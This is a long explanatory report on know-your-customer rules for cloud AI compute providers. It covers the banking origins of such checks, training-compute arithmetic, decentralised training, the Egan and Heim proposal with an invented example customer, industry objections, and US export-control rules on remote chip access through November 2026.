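# Know-your-customer rules for large-scale computing power, and whether they can cover decentralised AI training

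## What it means to know the customer for computing power

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing power are a proposed way for governments to find out who is training the most powerful AI models. Training such a model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which many developers rent instead of buying. Under a KYC rule, the companies that rent out the chips would have to identify their large customers, monitor how much those customers use, and tell the authorities when something looks risky. The name and the method come from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how the US government might apply them to computing power.

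A government that wants to know who is training a powerful model might ask the companies that rent out the chips. But no such company is involved if the developer owns its chips, or if many people each lend a few machines over the internet. Whether a check can identify the developer in each of these cases depends on what the check consists of and what a training run physically needs.

### The check as banks practise it

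In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) sets the customer due diligence rule for banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and some commodities dealers. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists the requirements. A firm must verify that the customer is who they claim to be. If the customer is a company, the firm must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it and an individual who controls it. The firm asks what the account is for and builds a profile of the customer's risk. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious transactions.

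The examination manual of the FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators set common standards, describes a criminal who owns a restaurant and uses it to launder cash. Restaurants normally deposit cash, so the bank has to compare the restaurant's deposits with those of similar businesses in the area. The FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"* lists dramatically different deposits as a warning sign for retail businesses. Such a sign doesn't prove a crime, and the FFIEC tells bank managers to concentrate on reporting suspicious activity rather than determining whether laundering is behind it.

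The method therefore needs a baseline. Banks have one because they know roughly what restaurants take in. For chips, BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, gives the example of a developer who seems to use far more computing power than the project it describes would need. Banks also know that some customers keep transactions small to avoid being reported. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the FFIEC's warning signs include deposits at or just under that sum. Bankers call this structuring, and the term is now also used in the debate about AI chips.

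FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to reform banks' anti-money-laundering programmes so that they yield more useful information about the most serious threats. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the proposal would have banks spend more effort on high-risk customers and less on low-risk ones, while keeping the duty of ongoing customer due diligence. Rules for chips that copy the banking model would face the same problem of deciding which few customers deserve the attention.

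### Chips, FLOP and clusters

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to an AI model into data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Compute comes from AI chips, which are processors that do a huge number of simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

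The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run has a size, which people state in total FLOP. A chip has a speed, which they state in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two abbreviations are easy to confuse, and a simple product connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time in seconds × fraction of peak speed achieved

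The last factor is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that the industry still uses as a yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. At 40% of that rate, a single H100 would need about 40,000 years for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, while 200,000 of them would need a little over ten weeks. A company that rents out chips already has much of the data for this calculation because, as Egan and Heim point out, it bills its customers by the chip-hour.

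Training at this scale would take a single chip 40,000 years, so developers use clusters, in which a fast network joins many chips so that they work in effect as one machine. Developers usually keep a cluster on one site because the chips exchange results constantly during training, and distance slows the exchange.

A developer can own its cluster or rent one from a compute provider, usually through the cloud, where the customer uses the hardware remotely over a network. Meta, Google and Amazon are big enough to own theirs. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most other developers relied on the cloud, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated that market outside China. Customer checks don't cover a company that trains on its own chips, because it has no outside provider to check it. Egan and Heim noted this gap but left open whether a scheme should also cover in-house compute.

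### Training a model and running it

A customer who rents ten thousand chips may not be training a model. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per answer than training does, but a popular product produces billions of answers. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. Sastry and colleagues cite this figure to support their view that most AI compute goes to running models. A very large bill is therefore weak evidence that a customer is building a new model, and a provider that wants to find out has to look at more than the total.

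Training also has stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text or other data, typically by predicting the next word. In fine-tuning, developers then continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that these later stages typically need much less compute than pretraining, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. A rule that counts only pretraining FLOP would therefore miss a growing part of the training.

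### How large a frontier run is

The largest training run with a public compute estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies seldom publish how much compute they use, so someone has very probably done a larger run by now.

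Growth at that speed makes it difficult to set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a legal duty applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. No publicly known model had reached it when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, but Grok 3 did a year later. As the frontier moves past a fixed threshold, the models above it also become harder to count. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed various thresholds through 2030, but warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, the total number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

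A frontier project uses tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). An H100 cost $34,000 at its release, so 100,000 of them would have cost $3.4 billion, excluding the building. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* describes Colossus as 200,000 chips in a single interconnected cluster. Epoch AI puts its power use at 280 megawatts, compared with 13 megawatts for the leading AI supercomputer of January 2019. Colossus therefore uses 1,400 watts per chip, which is more than the chip itself draws because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity.

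The biggest sites have since surpassed Colossus. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites use different kinds of chip, so analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing speed. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000. It was the largest by power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had the most computing capacity that month, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

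As an outside observer, Epoch AI makes these estimates from satellite pictures, permits and visible cooling equipment, and it expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site's owner may also divide it among many users and jobs, so a regulator can judge from a building's size what someone could train there, but not what anyone is training.

### Why compute looks governable

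Sastry and colleagues rest their case on four properties of compute:

- It is detectable, because a large run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that consumes large amounts of power.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and measure how fast they work.
- A concentrated supply chain produces it: one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes and on memory that comes mostly from three firms.

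It is hard to keep other people from using data and algorithms. Once somebody has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and in the 1970s the US government could not keep the RSA encryption method to itself. While one person is using a chip, though, nobody else can use it. This contrast seems right, and it explains why so many proposals for governing AI start with hardware.

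A concentrated chip supply chain and detectable data centres do not guarantee that a check on customers will work. A KYC rule depends on who rents the chips out, not who makes them, and chips from the same factory can end up with thousands of owners. At the end of 2025, however, five companies still held around 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Sastry and colleagues concede that a satellite image of a data centre does not show what models are inside, so a regulator would need the owner's help to find out. They add in a footnote that compute might become less detectable if training across many data centres, or on lower-quality hardware, became more viable.

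### Distributed and decentralised training

That footnote combines two developments that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) treats separately. (Janet Egan also co-wrote the KYC proposal.) Engineers used to call any training on several chips "distributed". Every frontier run now fits that description, so the term no longer distinguishes one from another, and the paper redefines it.

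Kryś and colleagues use *distributed training* to mean training across several distant sites, coordinated by one central organisation. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across multiple data centres. The main motive is electricity, because it is easier to get part of the power at each of several sites than all of it at one. They put the largest runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, as much as around 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

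In *decentralised training*, a community of contributors supplies the machines and no central entity is in charge. For example, the start-up Prime Intellect and its contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Both kinds of training draw on low-communication methods, which let separate machines exchange data much less often. Kryś and colleagues judge that the later stages of training suit these conditions especially well, so the shift towards reinforcement learning is relevant to scattered machines too.

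The definition of decentralised training describes a goal more than anything that existed when Kryś and colleagues wrote. They acknowledge that no training protocol had become fully decentralised. INTELLECT-1, for example, had an organiser. They distinguish two kinds of centre that a run may still have. A technical centre is a single server through which all copies of the model synchronise. An organisational centre is somebody who decides what each machine should do, checks that it is working and manages the resources. A run could lose its central server and keep its organiser, and a regulator would then still have a person to question. "Decentralised" is thus best taken as a matter of degree, covering runs with little central control as well as hypothetical ones with none.

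For a customer check, the number of parties involved in a training run matters more than the number of places where it happens. One company trained GPT-4.5, however many buildings it needed, and any provider that rented chips to that company could have identified it. A decentralised run may have a hundred contributors, some using machines they own and others each renting a handful of chips. A provider could correctly identify all its customers and still not know that the run existed.

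## How a KYC scheme for compute would work, step by step

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for the simpler case, in which one developer rents a large cluster from one company. A new unit in the US Department of Commerce would run the scheme. Most of it comes from the bank rules. The main difference is that a bank checks everyone who opens an account, while a compute provider would fully check only customers who use an exceptional amount of computing power.

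### Who falls under the scheme

The duties would fall on providers with enough fast chips for a customer to exceed a compute threshold. Egan and Heim named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle as examples. Providers would check both American and foreign customers, because Egan and Heim wanted to find dangerous projects at home and keep foreign armies from using US chips.

They proposed a threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of the time, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models. Later that year the same two authors, Heim and Egan (2023), supported the figure of 10^26 FLOP from President Biden's executive order in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. (Infrastructure as a service is the industry's name for this kind of cloud rental.) They estimated that a training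 run at that threshold would use 48,000 H100s for 60 days, and that renting them would cost at least $350 million. Government and industry would adjust the threshold over time, perhaps lowering it when better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, or raising it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

The provider keeps a running total of the compute each customer uses. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which give the provider time to finish the check. If a customer reaches the threshold before then, the provider ends its access. Egan and Heim expect this to be rare, because thousands of chips are hard to get at short notice, the buyer normally has to negotiate with a sales team, and most customers need either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

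A running total is a crude measure, though, because a customer can pass the threshold without training any model that large. Developers experiment and start again, and Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project can take two to four times the compute of the final training run.

### What the provider asks and what it reports

The full check starts with the customer providing proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and a list of its directors and board members. For key staff, and for the owners and controllers a bank would have to identify, the provider also records aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an identity document number. It compares all this with government registries. The customer outlines what it wants the chips for, and if it sublets them, the provider looks into the subtenants too.

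After that, the provider keeps monitoring the customer. It reviews the customer again if they buy more compute than their project should need, or if the chips seem to be training a model when the customer said they would only run one. How well a provider can tell training from running a model is a separate technical question. The provider also records whom it served and whom it refused, and shares information with other providers to catch customers who split their work among them.

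The government decides what counts as high risk, and the provider reports every customer that fits the description. Egan and Heim list seven factors the government could use. Five concern sanctions lists, export-control lists or ties to particular countries. The other two are funding from an unclear source and a request for far more compute than today's best models need. The list is therefore much better suited to export control than to safety. An American company with respectable investors could train a dangerous model without matching any of the seven factors, unless it requested that much compute.

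A customer can keep its access to compute after being reported. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would need a licence to sell above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations it considers a threat to US interests. A customer with unexplained funding would have to explain it, and might lose access if it didn't. The department could also order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the scheme's rules. Providers that deliberately failed to comply would pay penalties, and their employees could earn a reward for reporting them.

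*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version, in which KYC is one part of a system for halting large training runs altogether. Providers would have to refuse above-threshold compute to anyone they had not verified, and governments could also require approval for each user. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer who passes the check and fits no high-risk profile can go ahead without government approval.

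### Why rented chips are easier to control than sold ones

When Egan and Heim wrote their paper, US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but not from renting them through the cloud. Some members of Congress wanted to ban renting too. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban and argued that renting gives the government more control than selling does.

A company that exports a chip cannot take it back or see what the buyer does with it. A few chips are harmless, but a buyer can combine many small purchases into a cluster. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider knows how many hours each customer has used and can cut off access at any moment. A regulator could therefore let a Chinese company rent a few chips but refuse it a large cluster, and could change that decision later. Egan and Heim also argued that a ban would push Chinese customers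 towards their own country's chips or other suppliers, so the US would lose the income and no longer see what those customers were doing.

The argument seems sound for customers with good reason to keep renting from American companies. It is weaker for customers who can buy chips, or rent them from a foreign company that bought them earlier. Heim and Egan also mention that manufacturers might one day build usage controls into the chips, which would reduce the difference between the two cases.

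### Four roles for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give the provider a larger job. (Egan is one of the colleagues.) They compare it to an airline, which has to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. They describe four roles:

- A *securer* protects the customer's model and data from thieves.
- A *record keeper* stores who used how much compute and when, so that investigators can later trace a harmful model to its developer.
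- A *verifier* checks who the customer is, how much compute a job used, and whether the job was training a model or running one.
- An *enforcer* restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

The verifier checks customers' identities and keeps records to support those checks. It also measures customers' compute, classifies their jobs and can cut them off, tasks that concern what customers do as well as who they are. Egan and Heim's scheme already included much of this, so it covered more than the name "know your customer" suggests. The main addition is the securer's role, which has little to do with suspicion of the customer, since a model can be stolen from a provider even when its developer is honest and the provider knows the developer well.

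Providers are also more ready to take on some of the four roles than others. Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and cutting off accounts highly feasible because providers already do both. They think providers' security will stop opportunistic thieves, if customers also make some effort, but not state-backed hackers. Providers currently cannot check what data a model was trained on, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code or data.

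Egan and Heim had left open whether the duties should cover companies that train on their own chips. Heim and colleagues would include these companies, so that a developer could not escape the duties by calling its use internal. But a company has little reason to report itself, so they suggest outside scrutiny, such as protection for whistleblowers or inspections by the regulator. They suggest the same for developers with close financial ties to their provider.

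### One customer, from application to report

Suppose Larkfield, an invented software company in Delaware, asks a provider for 20,000 H100s for 60 days. It says it will use them to run a translation service. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips could do about 4×10^25 FLOP in that time. That is below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the provider makes only the light check that Egan and Heim suggest for ordinary cloud customers.

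On day 50 Larkfield asks for another 100 days. This would bring its total to about 1.1×10^26 FLOP, so the full check begins. Larkfield names its directors and its two owners, the founder with 60% and an investment fund with 40%. Its papers don't show where the fund's money comes from. The provider also notices that the chips run at a steady load day and night, whereas a translation service would have quiet hours. When the provider asks why, Larkfield replies that it has started to train a model of its own. On day 90 the provider reports Larkfield to the Commerce Department.

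| Point in the chain | What Larkfield knows | What the provider knows | What the Commerce Department knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Its real plans and its backers | Company name, size of the order, stated purpose | Nothing |
| Request for more time, day 50 | The same | That the total will pass the threshold | Nothing |
| Full check, days 50 to 90 | Who is behind the fund, if the fund has told it | Directors and owners, the gap in the funding, the change of purpose | Nothing |
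| Report, day 90 | The model's design and training data | The same as before | Larkfield's identity, the size of the job, the reasons for concern |
| Decision | How the model performs in its own tests | What the department has decided | Also whatever its own files contain about the fund |

If the department finds that a company on the Entity List is behind the fund, it can have the provider stop the training run. If the fund is harmless, the run continues, and the government at least knows who is training a large model and roughly how large it is, though not what the model can do.

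Larkfield had used 62% of the threshold amount before the government heard of it. If it had ordered all 160 days at once, the full check would have come before work began. The outcome also depended on Larkfield being fairly honest. If it had insisted that it was still translating, the provider would have had only the pattern of usage and the unexplained money as evidence.

### What the record of bank KYC shows

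Checking customers is expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022. Their later paper cites $56.7 billion for the US and Canada. Both estimates come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance services, and they cover more than customer checks. FinCEN's 2024 budget was much smaller, at $229 million.

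These sums do not measure how much illicit money the checks stop. Egan and Heim give no estimate of that, although it is the number one would most want before copying the method. Their historical evidence is about whether banks comply. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks followed them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports from banks rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. In 2024 the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures in its KYC procedures. Al Ramiah and colleagues take the fine as proof of how seriously governments can enforce such rules, but it also shows that a large bank's checks could fail badly half a century after the rules came in. Banking experience therefore gives good grounds to think that penalties would make compute providers report, but much weaker grounds to think that the reports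 would prevent harm.

Compute providers would have a far easier job than banks in one respect, because they would have far fewer customers to check. Banks have to sort through millions of account holders, most of whom they will never meet. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organisations in 2023 that trained models on the scale of 10^26 FLOP, so a provider could examine each one thoroughly, and government investigators could visit them in person.

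Other differences from banking make KYC harder for compute providers. Banks and police have decades of laundering cases to learn from. Nobody has a comparable record of dangerous training runs, so a provider would be watching for something it has never seen. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, points out two more differences in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). A bank can see the content of a transaction, while a cloud company generally cannot see what its customers do on its machines. US law also protects banks that report a customer, but this protection does not extend to cloud providers.

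Banks also have international support. Egan and Heim describe a task force that sets common standards against money laundering and a network of 166 national intelligence units that exchange information. They would like a similar body for compute. Heim and colleagues are less sure that countries would cooperate, because nearly all governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, but some may be happy to attract AI companies with looser rules.

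A bank rule that catches a modest share of launderers still makes crime more expensive. A compute scheme has far fewer customers, so there may be only one dangerous project to find in a given year. If the scheme misses that project, its good record with the other customers does little to make up for the failure.

### Objections from industry, and the replies

Most of the objections on record are to a broader rule than the one Egan and Heim proposed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify all their foreign customers, however small, and report those who trained large AI models. The proposal drew nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in the trade publication *Inside Cybersecurity*. BSA, an association of software companies, asked the department to consider separating the AI rules from the rules against hackers. The separation matters because several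 of the complaints are much weaker when the check applies only to very large customers.

**Privacy.** ITIF argued that providers would have to check Americans too, since any foreigner could claim to be American. Customers would have to send in scans of their identity documents, which hackers might steal. ITIF also doubted that US privacy law allows providers to hand over customers' names and addresses in this way. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, cloud companies and similar businesses, wrote that the department should not "require everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet". The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, saw a threat to free speech online (*Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk*, 2024).

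Heim and colleagues reply that a check on frontier developers would affect few companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's mostly protect people. This answers the point about a licence to use the internet, but it answers the rest only partly, because Egan and Heim's own list includes owners' home addresses and birth dates. Heim and colleagues also expect trouble with the EU, whose highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the US. The dispute was still open in June 2026, when Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, noted that critics consider cloud KYC incompatible with privacy rules. Their source is ITIF's 2024 filing, so they add no new evidence. They also write that nobody has yet studied in depth whether oversight through the cloud is legally feasible.

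ITIF says foreign customers do not want the US government to know why and how they use the cloud, and that their work may involve trade secrets. It says providers don't collect such details, partly because it's "none of their business". Egan and Heim answer that the scheme needs no access to a customer's code or data. The provider can work from its own bills and the cluster layout in the customer's order.

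ITIF is right that a report to the government would reveal something valuable, since a competitor would pay to learn that a company had begun a very large training run. Egan and Heim are also right that the provider already knows this. But reporting would let the government know too, and a foreign company may mind that more than its provider knowing.

The Commerce Department estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a 2022 survey of banks, in which a single KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses, and such costs could ruin a firm with thousands of cheap accounts.

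Heim and Egan reply that their threshold would spare these firms. The cost figures support them, since even the most expensive bank review in the survey would add about a thousandth of one percent to the $350 million price of a large run. Delay is a more serious problem than cost. A 210-day review would take more than three times as long as the 60-day run in their example, so a provider would have to start early or work much faster than the slower banks do.

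ITIF expects that the people the government most wants to find will lie about their identity. They may use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that someone else has already verified. The coalition cites a presidential advisory committee's 2023 conclusion that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse of US internet infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology has studied an alternative in which providers run programmes to deter abuse and the government may exempt them from the identity checks.

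But the committee was looking at abuse such as hacking, for which a few cheap servers may be enough. A stolen credit card would not cover the rent on 48,000 H100s. A well-funded shell company is a harder problem, and Egan and Heim accept that some customers will try to hide their owners. They propose asking for the owners' names and letting government investigators check the few large customers themselves. ITIF also predicts that some customers will stay just below the threshold. Dealing with them requires a different measure, because they may have given their true names.

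ITIF warned that law-abiding foreigners "might simply opt to go with an alternative non-U.S. cloud provider". Many of them already distrust American companies because the US CLOUD Act can require those companies to hand over data they store abroad. France has cited this law to justify rules that in effect shut US providers out of part of its market. ITIF fears that a duty to report foreign AI projects would give other governments a similar excuse.

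Egan and Heim agree with ITIF that the US would lose customers over time if it acted alone. In the short term, Egan and Heim expect data-protection laws and the faster connections of nearby data centres to keep many customers where they are. In the longer term, they want allied countries to adopt the same scheme, if necessary under the threat of losing access to US chips. Heim and colleagues suggest a gentler inducement, in which providers would report customers from an allied country to that country's government instead of the US government. The main disagreement with ITIF is over whether diplomacy can prevent the loss of customers. ITIF's filing gives no figure for how many would leave, and Heim and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how readily companies would move to avoid oversight.

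## What the law requires of compute providers

No US law in force in December 2026 requires cloud companies to identify everyone who rents enough chips to train a frontier model. Two presidents, the Commerce Department and the California legislature worked towards such a duty between 2021 and 2024, but no lasting requirement resulted. Compute providers must check customers under export control rules. The main one is a rule of 19 November 2026, meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they are not allowed to buy.

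### The general duty that never arrived

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The aim was to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names and disappearing before anyone could trace them.

The department had still not proposed any rules when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Under the order, providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. A run spread over many small sites would have fallen outside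 that definition, whatever its total size.

The January 2024 proposal, which ITIF and the web hosts objected to, would have put both orders into practice. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses it logged in from. As in banking, they would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to make the same checks. Once a provider knew that a foreign customer was training a large model, it would have had 15 days to report the run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates and type of chip, along with the customer's cybersecurity practices.

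The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the training reports. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still have finalised the identity-check requirement, but it appears not to have done so.

California came closest to a duty that covered American customers too. The legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, with a clause for anyone who operated a large computing cluster. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill (more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million), the operator would have had to:

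- record who the customer was, how it paid and what business purpose it had
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training runs and models promptly

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. SB 53, the AI safety law he signed a year later, imposes duties on the developers of frontier models but not on the companies that rent them chips.

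### How export control reached the cloud

Export controls have traditionally applied to objects. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, can require a licence to ship a chip to China. But if a Chinese company rents that chip in Malaysia, only data crosses the Chinese border. The bureau concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

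The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), put export controls on the weights, or parameters, of certain advanced models that their developers keep private. A foreign customer who trained such a model on a rented American cluster and then took it home would be exporting it. The rule listed this as a "red flag" for cloud providers, the bureau's term for a circumstance that should make a company ask questions before it goes ahead. A provider that ignored the flag risked aiding and abetting a violation. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if necessary, apply for a licence.

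The bureau never enforced the rule, and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. On the same day it published guidance on the use of American chips to train models for Chinese companies. Under the guidance, a supplier might need a licence to sell chips to a foreign cloud company if it knew that the cloud company would train models for a customer headquartered in China and that a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A supplier would rarely know that a model had such a purpose, because the customer would have good reason to hide it.

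A stricter check followed in January 2026, but it binds only the buyers of certain chips shipped to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the export controls on these chips. The bureau now judges applications to ship them case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. In return, the company that receives the chips must have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The bureau also wants a list of remote users who are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries.

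### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to foreign data centres in general. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once, on 19 November, while the public can still comment until 19 January 2027. Its origin is unusual. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for all AI.)

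The rule still controls chips, not the service of renting them out. A company needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip, or to pass it on abroad, if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to certain customers. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is based there. The bureau decides applications case by case.

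Suppose a Finnish company orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a firm in Dublin. The Dublin firm belongs to a holding company in Luxembourg, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen. Because the ultimate parent is in China, a seller who knows of the plan needs a licence before shipping the chips. If the Finnish company instead takes on the Dublin firm as a customer a year after delivery, the seller is no longer involved and the Finnish company needs the licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this requirement applies even to a holder of chips who had no part in the original sale. It also applies when a foreign manufacturer has built the chips into its own product.

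In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and an investigator can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out. The Finnish company would therefore be taking a risk if it accepted the Dublin address and asked nothing more. The bureau says that data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. This check is wider than the licence test. A Chinese investor with 30% of the Dublin firm would not normally be its parent, but the Finnish company would still have to look into the investor, who might control the firm by other means.

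Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of chip power. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that runs 500 H100s in Helsinki and another 500 in Oulu as one system must therefore count them together, which puts it over the limit. It is less clear whether computing power provided to several customers is also added together. Morrison Foerster write of compute provided to "companies" in the listed countries, while the bureau's introduction refers to "an entity". The difference could determine whether a data centre with ten small Chinese customers needs a licence. The law firm lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites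 as the main points on which companies should consider commenting.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show users of an online shop or social network. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. A large Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting foreign chips for its recommendations, but the data centre then has to know what the chips are being used for as well as who is renting them. A customer that wants to train a language model also has a new reason to claim that it is running a recommender system.

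Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then "face future export restrictions", which would make it hard for them to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster also warn that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal.

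### What the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The threshold therefore corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

or to about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which have a TPP of around 36,000 each.

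Such a cluster's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is its TPP of 12,000,000 divided by 16, which is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, the cluster does 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Many developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' peak speed without changing their TPP. The table shows how long a customer exactly at the threshold would need at 40% of the peak in either format.

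| Size of the training run | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 53 years | 26 years |

A Chinese company that stays below the limit cannot train a frontier model at that one data centre in any useful time, but it can still do substantial training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that fully training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800. That chip is a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips but the same speed in the formats used for training. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 758 chips would have completed this training in about five months.

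The threshold is very low compared with the general proposals. Heim and Egan's example of a 10^26 FLOP run needed 48,000 H100s, more than sixty times the threshold. Unlike their running total, the threshold does not depend on how long the chips are used, because TPP measures speed. On its face, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for ten years without a licence, but renting 800 for a week would exceed the threshold.

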